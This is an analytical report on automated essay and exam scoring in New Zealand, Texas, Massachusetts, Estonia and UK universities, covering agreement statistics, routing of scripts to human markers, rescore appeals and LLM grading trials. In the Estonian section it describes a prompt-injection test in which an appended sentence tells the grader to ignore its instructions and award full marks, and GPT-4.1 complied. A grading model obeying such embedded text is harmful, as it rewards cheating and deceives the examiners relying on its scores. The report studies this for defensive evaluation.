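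Human marking doesn't catch every problem with the text either. ClearPoint found in 2025 that NZQA did not receive students' final submissions directly. It rebuilt them from snapshots that the test software saved at intervals of about 30 seconds to five minutes, and nothing showed for certain which snapshot was the final answer. If the software picks the wrong one, the model and the human may both give the same score to the wrong version.

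### Why the checked scripts can't stand for the rest

All of the agreement figures for May 2026 come from the scripts that NZQA chose for human marking because they were difficult or risky. Dong and Darr therefore warn against treating the figures as estimates of performance on all responses.

The model may do better on the easier scripts that nobody checked, but the choice of which scripts to check affects the figures in several ways. Low-confidence scripts probably lower the agreement. Scripts near the pass line have similar scores, which lowers QWK, while adding very low and very high scores raises it.

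In the September 2024 trial, before NZQA introduced the routing, the in-house model's exact agreement with human markers was 69.7% on about 70,000 pieces. It was 79.7% on the May 2025 scripts, which were mostly near the pass line. Dong and colleagues suggest that further training explains the improvement. The different selection of scripts could also have contributed, so these figures do not support the idea that scripts near the line are the hardest for the model.

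The same problem affects comparisons over time. Exact agreement on elements rose from 72.7% in September 2025 to 79.6% in May 2026, and retraining may have helped. But NZQA had used the commercial model's scores to select the September scripts, and had left out a group with very low or very high scores. The questions, students and markers also changed.

The most serious gap is that the scripts humans check leave out many of the errors that carry a score far past the pass line. Suppose the pass line is 22 out of 32 and the model gives 27 to a script that deserves 20. If the model doesn't flag the script, no human reads it, and it never enters the data used to judge the model. A human does read a script that deserves 27 and receives 21, because 21 is near the line.

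Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of about 500 to 1,000 scripts. If NZQA drew 1,000 from all scripts, about 300 would be ones humans were going to mark anyway, leaving 700 from the unread group. Even if all 700 results were right, the results of up to about 0.4% of students in the unread group, or about 165 of some 38,500, could still be wrong. Drawing all 1,000 from the unread group would reduce that limit to 0.3%, or about 115 students. NZQA could then combine this sample with the routed scripts, weighting each group properly, to measure agreement across the whole test.

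An extra 1,000 scripts would add only about 6% to the human marking. Using ordinary software to identify empty responses could offset some of that time. In September 2025, the low-confidence group included 1,360 empty responses, about a quarter of the group.

Dong and Darr also suggest marking the random sample twice, which would show how much of the 1.2-point error comes from differences between human markers. Dong and colleagues cite a typical human-to-human QWK of about 0.6 per element, but that figure comes from published research and a trial of another writing test, so it can't establish that the model agrees with New Zealand's markers more closely than they agree with one another.

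### Reducing the boundary group

Because agreement was high, Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could make the boundary group smaller, or have humans review the model's scores instead of marking without seeing them.

Having humans mark fewer scripts makes sense if the current margin includes scripts whose results have very little chance of changing. High average agreement doesn't justify narrowing the margin too far, though, because even with a typical error of only 1.2 points, a script half a point from the pass line has a one-in-three chance of being on the wrong side. NZQA could set the margin by using its existing blind marks to count how many results changed at each distance from the line.

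Replacing blind marking would save time on each script, but the human mark would no longer be an independent check. Because NZQA retrains the model on human marks, the model would also begin to learn from marks that its own scores had influenced. If NZQA makes this change, it should still have a random sample of the boundary group marked blind, to measure the effect and to provide training data free of that influence.

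The teachers' union paper raises another drawback of reducing human marking. Teachers who mark national assessments learn what the standard requires and how students tend to respond to the questions. The paper accepts a role for AI but argues that teachers should keep control of high-stakes marking. Under the current routing, the remaining markers mostly see scripts near the pass line and few that are clearly good or clearly weak. A random sample would give them a somewhat wider range.

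The education minister wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking by 2028, even for work that schools have traditionally assessed themselves, according to the Otago Daily Times. The results from the writing test can't show whether that would work. Dong and Darr say each new standard would need a redesigned model, its own training data and separate tests of accuracy and fairness. Each standard would also need its own boundary margin, because the typical error could be much larger than 1.2 points, and work with several grades has several boundaries where an error can change the result.

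## Texas: a quarter of answers go to human scorers

In Texas, as in New Zealand, software scores written answers first and humans then score a selection, but until December 2025 Texas chose that selection without regard to grade boundaries. In spring 2024 the software scored 9.7 million answers in the state's reading tests, and about 28% then went to humans. Schools can also request a human rescore, and tens of thousands of requests now show how well appeals work as a safeguard.

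### The test and the engine

Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from grade 3 into high school. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they generally must pass five end-of-course exams, two of them in English, to graduate. Anyone who fails a STAAR test must receive extra instruction. Three cut scores divide results into four performance levels, and only the lowest is a fail.

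The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that a 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers. The state began scoring them with an "automated scoring engine" in December 2023, after training it on about 3,000 answers that humans had scored twice. Cambium Assessment, the company behind the engine, retrains it during each spring test on answers that humans have just scored, and then rescores all the answers.

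The engine is an older kind of machine-learning system, not a generative model. It measures features such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning to predict the score a human would give. Like New Zealand's in-house model, it can't follow an instruction that a student hides in an answer. State officials object to calling it AI, but Walter Stroup, a former University of Texas professor, told The Austin Chronicle that it is still machine learning.

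### Which answers a human scores

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical study of the reading tests, gives three reasons for sending an answer to a human. Each test had two short answers, worth one or two points, and an essay worth ten.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
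| Condition code (unusual answer) | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score becomes final. Two people score each essay on ideas and language conventions. If their scores differ by more than one point on either, an expert decides. According to press reports, humans scored about a quarter of answers in 2025 and 2026 as well.

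A separate statistical model estimates the engine's confidence by predicting whether the engine's score will match a human's. Answers in the lowest tenth by confidence go to a human, but the actual share was higher because either the original or the retrained engine could flag an answer. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), many of the flagged answers lie on the border between two scores.

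Setting the threshold at a tenth of answers makes the workload predictable but ignores how hard each question is. On a one-point question in grade 9, the engine matched the human on 95.1% of the low-confidence answers, slightly more often than two humans matched each other. The state had people score 75,321 of those answers. It sent fewer, 63,919, to human scorers on a two-point question in grade 4, even though the engine matched the human on only 56.7% of the low-confidence answers there. Using the same minimum probability of a correct score for every question, as CHiL(L)Grader does within a course, would have moved scorers from the first question to the second.

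### Zeros that no human checks

A condition code is a label the engine attaches to an unusual answer. The 2024 study shows that most answers with these codes did not go to human scorers, although the Texas Education Agency said in its 2023 description that they did. Six of the nine codes led straight to a score of zero. Five of those six covered answers that were blank, contained only a refusal such as "I don't know", repeated the same text, were mainly in Spanish, or were too short (eight words or fewer for essays). The sixth covered essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the passage, question or directions.

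These rules gave a zero to about 10% of all essays, or some 320,000, and to nearly 16% of those in grade 3. Most of these zeros are probably right, since a blank answer deserves no points. But copying is harder to judge. A nine-year-old who quotes most of a paragraph and adds two good sentences could get a zero without a human reading the essay.

The random check doesn't cover these answers either. It sampled 9.0% of essays, which is what a 10% draw gives after the automatic zeros are removed. The study's agreement figures also leave out answers with condition codes, so they can't be used to judge whether the zeros were fair. Having people read even 1,000 of the copied essays would help answer that.

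Expert scorers read about 65,000 answers that the final engine had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, and gave a zero to 97% to 100% of them, depending on the question. The study suggests that the state could stop sending these answers to humans. The "unusual score" code was more useful. It flagged nearly 30,000 essays, such as very short ones with a high score, and the experts' scores for them ranged from zero to full marks. A third code, for other answers that looked unscorable, was hardly used because the company had too few examples to train it.

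Humans score every written answer on the Spanish version of the test, but a student who answers the English version mainly in Spanish gets an automatic zero. That happened to about 0.1% of answers.

### Why poor agreement can be a good sign

The study compared the engine with human scorers using fixed criteria. On short answers, the engine's exact agreement with the final human score had to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans, and its QWK no more than 0.10 below theirs. On essays, its QWK had to be at least 0.70. The engine's average score also had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the humans' average. On the random sample, the engine met the criteria for all 24 questions.

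Cambium had already used 29% of the short answers and 17% of the essays in that sample to retrain and test the engine. On the short answers Cambium had held back from training, the engine failed on one grade 10 question, where it agreed with human scorers 77.0% of the time and humans agreed with each other 84.1% of the time.

Agreement was much lower on the answers the engine was unsure of. The table gives averages across questions.

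| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: two humans agree exactly | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: engine and human agree exactly | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: QWK, engine and human | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Essay ideas (0–6): engine and human agree exactly | 53.8% | 38.4% |
| Essay ideas (0–6): QWK, engine and human | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The engine did poorly in the second column, but students never received those scores because a human's score replaced them. If the engine had done as well on low-confidence answers as on the random sample, its confidence would have been useless for choosing which answers to send to humans, and the human scoring would have been largely wasted. Agreement between humans also fell by 6 points on these answers, so some were hard for anyone to score, but the engine's agreement fell by nearly 15 points.

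How many disagreements did this routing catch? Once the random sample and the coded answers are set aside, about 19% of the remaining short answers had low confidence. The engine differed from the human on 27.5% of these, compared with 12.9% of short answers overall. The share of disagreements caught is therefore:

0.19 × 27.5 / 12.9 ≈ 40%

The confidence rule caught roughly twice as many disagreements as picking 19% of the answers at random, which would have caught 19% of them. Among the short answers that kept the engine's score, a human would still have scored nearly one in ten differently, which is less often than two humans differ.

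The same calculation gives a worse result for essays. About 7.5% of the essays that kept the engine's score, or nearly 150,000, would have had an ideas score that differed from the humans' by at least two points out of six. Some of these gaps would reflect inconsistency among the humans. The rest would reach students unless someone requested a rescore, and in spring 2024 the state received only 2,758 such requests for written answers in reading.

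### A boundary rule that only looks upward

If a Texas student's total is one point short of the next performance level, a human automatically rescores the essay at no charge. This rule has applied since the December 2025 tests (Texas Education Agency, 2026). House Bill 8 requires automatic human rescoring of certain reading tests only from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency announced an earlier start in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

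In Texas, a student one point below the pass line gets another reading, but a student who narrowly passes by mistake does not. New Zealand checks scripts on both sides of its line. If the engine scores too high as often as too low, rereading only the scripts below the line raises the pass rate slightly without making the engine more accurate. The state may accept that, since it protects students from being failed by mistake.

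One point is also a narrow margin for an essay worth ten, but it may still involve a lot of reading because there are three boundaries. Northside, a San Antonio district, said automatic rescoring affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

### Asking for a rescore

A parent or a school can question a score, but the district's testing staff have to file the request. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* sets a $50 charge if the score does not improve. A human does the rescoring, and the state does not lower scores. In England, by contrast, Ines's school would have to warn her that a review could lower her marks.

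| Spring | Requests (reading) | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | about 21,600 | nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | over 13,300 | 21% |

The 2024 and 2026 figures come from *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune report published by KSAT. The 2025 results come from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), which appeared while the state was still reviewing requests.

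Dallas has challenged scores every year. In 2024 it asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points. (The statewide count for that spring is lower, perhaps because it covers only reading and counts requests instead of answers.) Scores rose on 35% of the 5,420 tests it sent for review in 2025, and on 34% of more than 5,100 in 2026.

Dallas chose which tests to send, so rates like these don't mean that a third of all scores were wrong. Suppose a district has 1,000 essays, with 50 scored too low and 50 scored too high. Its teachers read them and send in 60, including 20 of those scored too low. Rescoring raises a third of the 60, although only 5% of all the scores were too low. It misses the other 30 that were too low and all 50 that were too high, because the teachers didn't send them in.

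The state prefers to point out that in 2026, scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of written answers in reading. That figure is misleading in the opposite direction, because it counts a score as correct whenever nobody rescored the answer. In the example, the same method would give an error rate of 2%.

Districts also differ in how they choose tests to submit for rescoring. KSAT reports that Northside used internal modelling to help pick campuses and submitted 60 tests from one of them, and three reached a higher performance level. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City requested 597 rescores, and 29% of those in grades 3 to 8 led to a change, compared with 8% in high school English. One district told the Tribune that it now submits tests that are two points short of the next level, because the state already rescores those that are one point short.

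Humans had given 42% of the scores that went up in 2026, although they score only about a quarter of answers. This doesn't prove that humans are worse scorers than the engine, since they get the hardest answers, and the comparison would need the number of requests for each group. In the 2024 study, two human readers gave different scores for ideas to 36% of essays. If the second reader was as likely to be more generous as more severe, a fresh reading would raise the scores of about 18% of essays, whoever scored them first. This is only a rough guide, because the reported essay score combines two elements and two readings, but it suggests that ordinary differences between readers could explain many successful appeals.

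Districts' selection of tests is a less convincing explanation for the grade 3 results in 2025. Dallas submitted about 450 of those tests, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the grade 3 tests that districts submitted went up. Districts are unlikely to be so much better at picking tests in one grade than in others, so the engine or the first human scorers may have consistently mis-scored answers to that year's essay question. The state attributed rescoring changes in general to the scoring scale and the variability of judging writing. A blind reading of a few hundred randomly chosen grade 3 essays could have tested that explanation.

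At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests and moved seven students from a fail to a pass in English. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. The principal told the Longview News-Journal that few parents at his school, where most families have low incomes, would risk $50 on a rescore. Students there depend on the district to pay. Another district, North East in San Antonio, requested no rescores in 2026 after concluding that they would not improve scores or campus ratings.

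If districts paid for every unsuccessful request in 2026, the bill was about $2.6 million, or $190 for each score that went up. Schools also need to see an answer to judge whether to challenge its score. After the first test with the engine, the state didn't release students' answers because it might reuse the questions. The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) offered districts appointments to view essays that had scored zero, but staff would not discuss rescore requests at those appointments.

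### School ratings and takeovers

STAAR results also determine much of the A to F rating that each school and district receives. If a school fails for five years in a row, the state education commissioner must either close it or replace the district's elected board. The Austin Chronicle reported in 2026 that the state had taken over four districts since the previous October, and that public school advocates questioned whether the engine had contributed to those districts' low scores.

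Some districts had already sued. Their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the commissioner had introduced computer scoring without ensuring that results stayed valid and reliable. In July 2025 the court ruled for the state. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

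Much of the suspicion goes back to the engine's first test, in December 2023, when the number of zeros rose. The state pointed out that most students who sit the December test are retaking it, and that the redesigned rubric allows a zero for an essay with no clear structure or evidence. A year earlier, only a missing answer scored zero. The spring 2024 study gives the state some support, because on the random sample the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than the human scorers did on all eight essay questions. This is evidence against the engine being harsher in general, but the sample leaves out automatic zeros, so the study doesn't cover them.

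Even a fair engine's scores can determine a school's rating if the school is near the boundary between two letters. Dallas estimated that rescoring in 2026 raised five campuses' ratings by one letter, one from D to C and four from C to B. In Arlington, 38 campuses received higher scores after rescoring in December 2025, and some rose from F to D. These results don't show that better scoring would have prevented a takeover. To find out, the state would have to rescore a random sample of tests from the schools that triggered each takeover, including tests whose scores might fall.

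The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained credit in a September 2026 correction, after experts reviewed answers of a word or phrase. The engine was not involved because it does not score those answers.

### What the state saves

Figures for the savings vary because they measure different things. The state has said since 2024 that having humans score every answer would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, which is an estimate of the cost it avoided. The $9.8 million figure it later gave The Austin Chronicle is its net saving from 2023 to 2024.

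The reports give different staff numbers. In 2024 an official told The Texas Tribune that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000. The later report describes a drop of almost 10,000 scorers from about 15,000. Both imply a cut of about two-thirds, but neither explains why the totals differ. The larger figures may cover more tests or a longer period.

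### Massachusetts: one teacher finds 1,400 errors

Audits and confidence rules can both miss a technical fault. Massachusetts scores its grade 3 to 8 English essays by computer and has humans read 10% of them as a check, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Essays that the system cannot score go to a human. In summer 2025, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, the state education department told Boston.com (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025).

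In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays. An assistant superintendent re-rated three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and the third essay, which had received zero out of seven, deserved six. After the department learned of the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The department said the problem was resolved in early August and described the cause only as a technical issue. It also said that the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, which is hard to reconcile with 1,400 essays, or nearly ten per district.

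If the 10% check was random, humans would have read about 140 of the faulty essays. But they would have been scattered among 75,000 checked essays, where ordinary disagreements between human and computer are far more common. The faulty essays would barely have changed the average agreement, so a check would have been much more likely to catch the problem if it sent every gap of several points to an investigator.

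The teacher's query worked because the scores were still provisional. Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results and time to report problems before it issues the full reports in the fall. Her district's report also led to corrections for students in other districts, whereas a Texas rescore request covers only the test the district submits. In grade 10, where every Massachusetts essay gets one computer score and one human score, a zero for an essay worth six would have stood out against the human score even if no one had complained.

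## Model scores as drafts: trials with essays, school mocks and mathematics exams

Texas and New Zealand let software decide most scores without a human reading the answer. A more cautious policy is to have the model draft every score and a human make the final decision, or to give students the model's score only as feedback. Trials published in 2026 show that these draft scores can look right on average but be very inaccurate for individual students, especially the strongest and the weakest.

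### Fifty bioscience essays

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) tested whether students could use ChatGPT to estimate how good their own essays were (*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*). They chose 50 first-year essays of about 1,500 words from a UK university to cover a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, such as content and organisation, each out of 100. The overall mark was a weighted average of the seven.

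ChatGPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) then marked the essays on the same criteria, each with four different prompts. The table shows how far the models' average overall marks were from the human average of 66.1.

| What the model received | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric, each essay on its own | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Rubric, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
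| Rubric and examples of human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Rubric and examples of human marks and feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The model's marks for individual essays differed from the academic's much more than these averages suggest. Its overall marks ranged from 24 below the academic's to 21 above. On the organisation criterion, the model gave one essay 40 marks more than the academic did, and another 37 fewer.

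The models gave weak essays higher marks than the academic did, and strong essays lower marks. According to the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay the academic marked at 50, and about 67 to one the academic marked at 80.

When each version marked 15 of the essays five times, the overall marks typically varied by only 1.5 to 2 points, so marking an essay again would not reveal the problem. A student who asked ChatGPT twice would probably get much the same wrong mark and might trust it more.

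Part of the pattern may come from the human marks, because a single academic who gives an essay 50 may have been harsh. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies that found correlations between two human markers of 0.47 to 0.93. If the correlation were 0.6 here, a second academic would give an average of about 56 to essays that the first had given 50. That would explain about six of the 16 extra marks, but not why the models' marks were so bunched together, since a second academic would presumably use as wide a range as the first. Kay and colleagues suggest comparing models with a consensus of several markers in future.

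### Why a good average can mislead a student

Suppose the essays that humans marked 50 and 80 are the only two in a class. The model's average is 66.5, only slightly above the human average of 65. But on the usual UK scale, the human marks are a lower second and a first, while the model's marks, 66 and 67, are both upper seconds. The weaker student may stop revising because the essay already seems good enough, and the stronger one may rewrite work that didn't need it. The Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) is correct about the average, but it would mislead the first-class student, whose essay the model marked lower than humans did.

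A model can match the human average without being able to tell good essays from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave physics essays an average of 66.3. With only the rubric, the model graders averaged 53.6. After they had seen five essays with human marks, their average rose to 64.0, but the spread of their marks narrowed to less than that of the human marks. According to the study, a grader can produce this result by learning which marks are usual.

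Newer models also bunch their marks toward the middle. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities in March 2026. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments and used each model's best prompt for the rest. All three models still overvalued the weakest work and undervalued the strongest, even though GPT-5.4's prompt told it to avoid squeezing marks into the middle. Averaging the three models' marks didn't correct this because they made the same kind of error. A rule based on the models' stated confidence could not have picked out the bad draft marks either.

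OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on the same assignments, gives these results for the three models combined:

| University | Same degree class as the human | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

A student who relied on the combined mark would therefore have expected the wrong degree class between 37% and 65% of the time, depending on the university. OPRAISE reports that the models are least accurate at the boundaries between a first and an upper second (70) and between a pass and a fail (40). This fits the bunching, because both boundaries are away from the middle. Near the boundary at 60, the models and humans agreed on average, but a typical error of five marks could put an individual essay in the wrong class.

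The evidence for models is better on school exam questions. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on 32,534 answers from GCSE mock exams, each marked by two examiners. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. The three researchers work for Medly AI, which has an interest in the result, but the dataset is large and covers five subjects, including English essays and handwritten mathematics. A university can't assume the same accuracy on its own assignments, given how much results varied between three psychology departments.

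### Estonia's school-leaving essays

Estonia plans to move its national exams online, and *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (January 2026) tested whether models could help mark the essays. The researchers used 781 essays by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders from a trial exam in spring 2024. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a total out of 27. The models marked one criterion at a time, so each essay needed nine runs. Marking all the ninth-grade essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20, less than three cents per essay.

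| Model | Grade | Average difference from humans | MAE | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9 | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 9 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 9 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

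The range in the last column runs from the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones, so it can be wider than the gap between the two raters' totals. Even so, the share of model totals inside it ranged from 36% to 68%, so the researchers' conclusion that the models always stayed within the human range is too strong. Their results do support using a model to assist with the ninth-grade essays, especially as newer models may do better. GPT-4.1 scored the twelfth-grade essays far too generously, and telling it to be stricter reduced the excess only from 4.68 points to 4.27.

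Human marking in Estonia also has problems. In the real twelfth-grade exam, two people mark each essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker. Students appealed 96 results that year, and 60% of the appeals led to a higher score.

The researchers propose two ways to divide the work. In one, a model replaces one of the two raters and a human moderator settles large differences. In the other, a model marks first and flags borderline cases and essays with conflicting scores for human raters. In both, experts would first choose the model by testing it on human-marked essays, and they would remain responsible for the final grades.

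The first arrangement keeps a human reading of every essay, but the existing 30% rule for sending essays to a third reader would miss a model's consistent overscoring. GPT-4.1 scores grade 12 essays too high by an average of 17% of the 27-point scale. If the exam board averaged the model's score with one human's, students would gain about 2.3 points on average and, assuming the 30% refers to the full scale, few essays would go to a third reader. The board would have to correct the model's scores before averaging them, which the researchers include as an option.

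They also tested manipulation on 100 ninth-grade essays by adding one sentence to the end of each, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and give the maximum score. Without any protective instructions, GPT-4.1 gave the essays an average of 6.43 more points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

Averaging the model's score with a human's would halve such a gain but still leave the cheat more than three points ahead. The 30% rule would not reliably catch the manipulation either. The model already scored ninth-grade essays 1.71 points higher than people did, so the average gap after an attack would be 8.14 points, almost exactly 30% of 27, and many manipulated essays would fall just below the threshold. The human rater offers better protection because they read the same essay and can hardly miss the added sentence, provided that they report it and the board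 discards the model's score.

### A mathematics exam: how many drafts need changing

Sapkota and Murshed recommend that a model draft the marks and an instructor approve them. Their results from July 2026 suggest how much the instructor would have to correct. They compared two prompts on the 28 scripts from their discrete mathematics exam. The strict prompt required complete justification, while the lenient one gave credit for valid ideas despite poor notation. The table shows the average error in the total mark.

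| Model | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

These errors are large given that the human totals spanned only about 30 marks. If the totals were spread evenly over that range, giving every student the middle mark would produce an average error of 7.5 marks, slightly lower than the best model's.

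The best models matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of individual questions. The exam had 28 scripts with seven questions each, so an instructor who corrected every draft mark she disagreed with would have to change about 153 of 196. She would also have to work out every mark herself to know which ones to change, and she probably wouldn't save much time, though the researchers didn't measure this. Running the models also added work for the instructor, since Claude Opus 4.7 stopped when it reached a usage limit and Gemini 3.5 Flash could handle the scripts only in three batches.

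Smaller errors can still change a student's grade. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a November study of handwritten university exams, Claude Code gave on average 0.68 marks more than the human grader, even with three files of marking instructions. According to the study, it is good enough to help instructors but not to replace them for students near a grade boundary.

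The lenient prompt brought the marks closer to the human's but didn't always improve the ranking of the students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between the model's totals and the human's fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 scripts, chance could explain the drop. If a model ranks scripts better than it marks them, a school could use only the ranking and let teachers decide what mark each place should get.

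### Double Marker: the model ranks, the teachers set the scale

Double Marker does this for GCSE English mocks, the practice exams that schools set before the real ones. No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes the process, and the company's own account of the pilot adds details:

1. Pupils write in booklets with a barcode on every page. The school scans the booklets, and software transcribes the handwriting.
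2. A model compares scripts from the same school with one another and judges which is better, without using a rubric. The results place all the scripts on a scale, for instance from 0 to 40.
3. The company takes 20% of the scripts from every school and has the model compare them across schools. This puts all the schools on one scale, so that a strong school's marks might run from 4 to 39 and a weaker one's from 0 to 36.
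4. Teachers mark a selected sample of answers using the exam board's rubric. They don't see the model's scores.
5. Software adjusts the model's scale to bring it as close as possible to the teachers' marks and to remove any general harshness or generosity.
6. If a teacher's mark is very different from the model's score, the system flags the script. A senior marker reviews it and can override the model.

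Here is an invented example of the adjustment, using a straight line. Suppose the model gives three scripts 10, 20 and 30, and teachers give them 12, 19 and 26. The formula that converts the model's scores to the teachers' scale is:

teacher's scale = 5 + 0.7 × model's score

A script that scored 36 and that no teacher read would then receive about 30 marks. The adjustment corrects scores that are too high, too low or too close to the middle, but it can't correct the ranking of the scripts. If the model ranks a worse script above a better one, the better one still gets the lower mark.

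Comparing scripts also makes it harder for a model to give everyone a middling mark, because it has to prefer one script to the other. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that the company's model agrees with human judges on 82% to 83% of comparisons, while two humans agree on about 85%. They write that most of the large disagreements they have examined came from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. They haven't found a way to trick the model into giving a top mark, but they list tests with deliberate attacks as future work.

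In June and July 2026, 14 secondary schools tried Double Marker with Year 10 pupils, aged 14 or 15. No More Marking, the developer, says that each teacher marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts, that schools had their results within two weeks, and that heads of department found the marks accurate. It called the pilot very successful but gave no figures for accuracy. It planned a second trial with 50 schools for the autumn.

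No More Marking says its product saves teachers about 90% of their marking work. That would be right for a teacher who otherwise marks 60 to 70 scripts, but it also means that teachers mark only about a tenth of the answers. Most marks come from the model's ranking. An answer can be flagged only by comparison with a teacher's mark, so the senior marker gets no flags on answers that teachers haven't marked.

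That may be acceptable in a mock, which doesn't count towards the GCSE. A fair check of the unread scripts would need a new random sample, because the software has already fitted the model's scores to the sample that set the scale.

### Does a marker who sees the draft still judge independently?

Teachers using Double Marker don't see the model's scores when they mark, and neither do New Zealand's markers. Sapkota and Murshed recommend a policy in which the instructor starts from the model's draft score, but seeing that score may pull her own mark towards it. The bioscience, Estonian and mathematics studies show how wrong a draft can be, but nobody in them marked with a draft in view, so they don't show how much of the error a human would remove or how much time the draft would save.

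The pull matters even if it is modest. Let h be the mark a person would give without help, d the model's draft, and w the share of the gap that the person gives up:

final mark = h + w × (d − h)

Suppose w is 0.25. With the average errors from the bioscience study, the essay that deserves 50 gets a draft score of 66 and a final score of 54. The essay that deserves 80 gets a draft score of 67 and a final score of about 77. Human marking has removed most of the error, but the weaker essay still gets four marks too many and the stronger one about three too few.

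The pull would also inflate the agreement between human and model, since their gap on the weaker essay shrinks from 16 marks to 12.

An experiment could measure the pull directly. Markers would all read the same scripts, but a randomly chosen half would see drafts from a strict prompt and the rest would see drafts from a lenient one. If the lenient drafts averaged eight marks more and the markers who saw them gave two marks more, w would be 2/8, or 0.25. Adding a third group with no drafts would show how much time the drafts save and whether they improve the marks.

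If markers score an essay before seeing the model's score, it cannot influence their first judgement. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) describes an experiment in which ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones first marked 50 English essays on their own. They then saw the model's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their marks. Because the first marks were recorded, researchers can see what each person changed and whether the change was an improvement. They cannot tell from this design how the same people would have marked if they had seen the model's scores first.

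The drawback is that a person still has to mark every script, so any saving has to come from other work. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) suggests that a model could replace the second marker, as e-rater did in the GRE, and send a question to a senior marker only when the two scores are far apart. Or it could draft the written feedback once the human has decided the score. Drafting feedback could save a lot of typing, but a marker would have to trim it, since the models' feedback in OPRAISE was three to eight times as long as the 100 to 200 words that human markers wrote.

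The first idea would waste senior markers' time if the model's marks bunched towards the middle. If the model made the same errors as in the bioscience study, a rule that flagged gaps of ten marks or more between human and model would flag the typical essay at 50 and the typical essay at 80, even if the human had marked both correctly. Senior markers would spend much of their time on the best and worst work, and would miss human errors that brought a mark closer to the middle. Adjusting the model's scale first, as Double Marker does, would reduce pointless flags.

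### Students who see the score first

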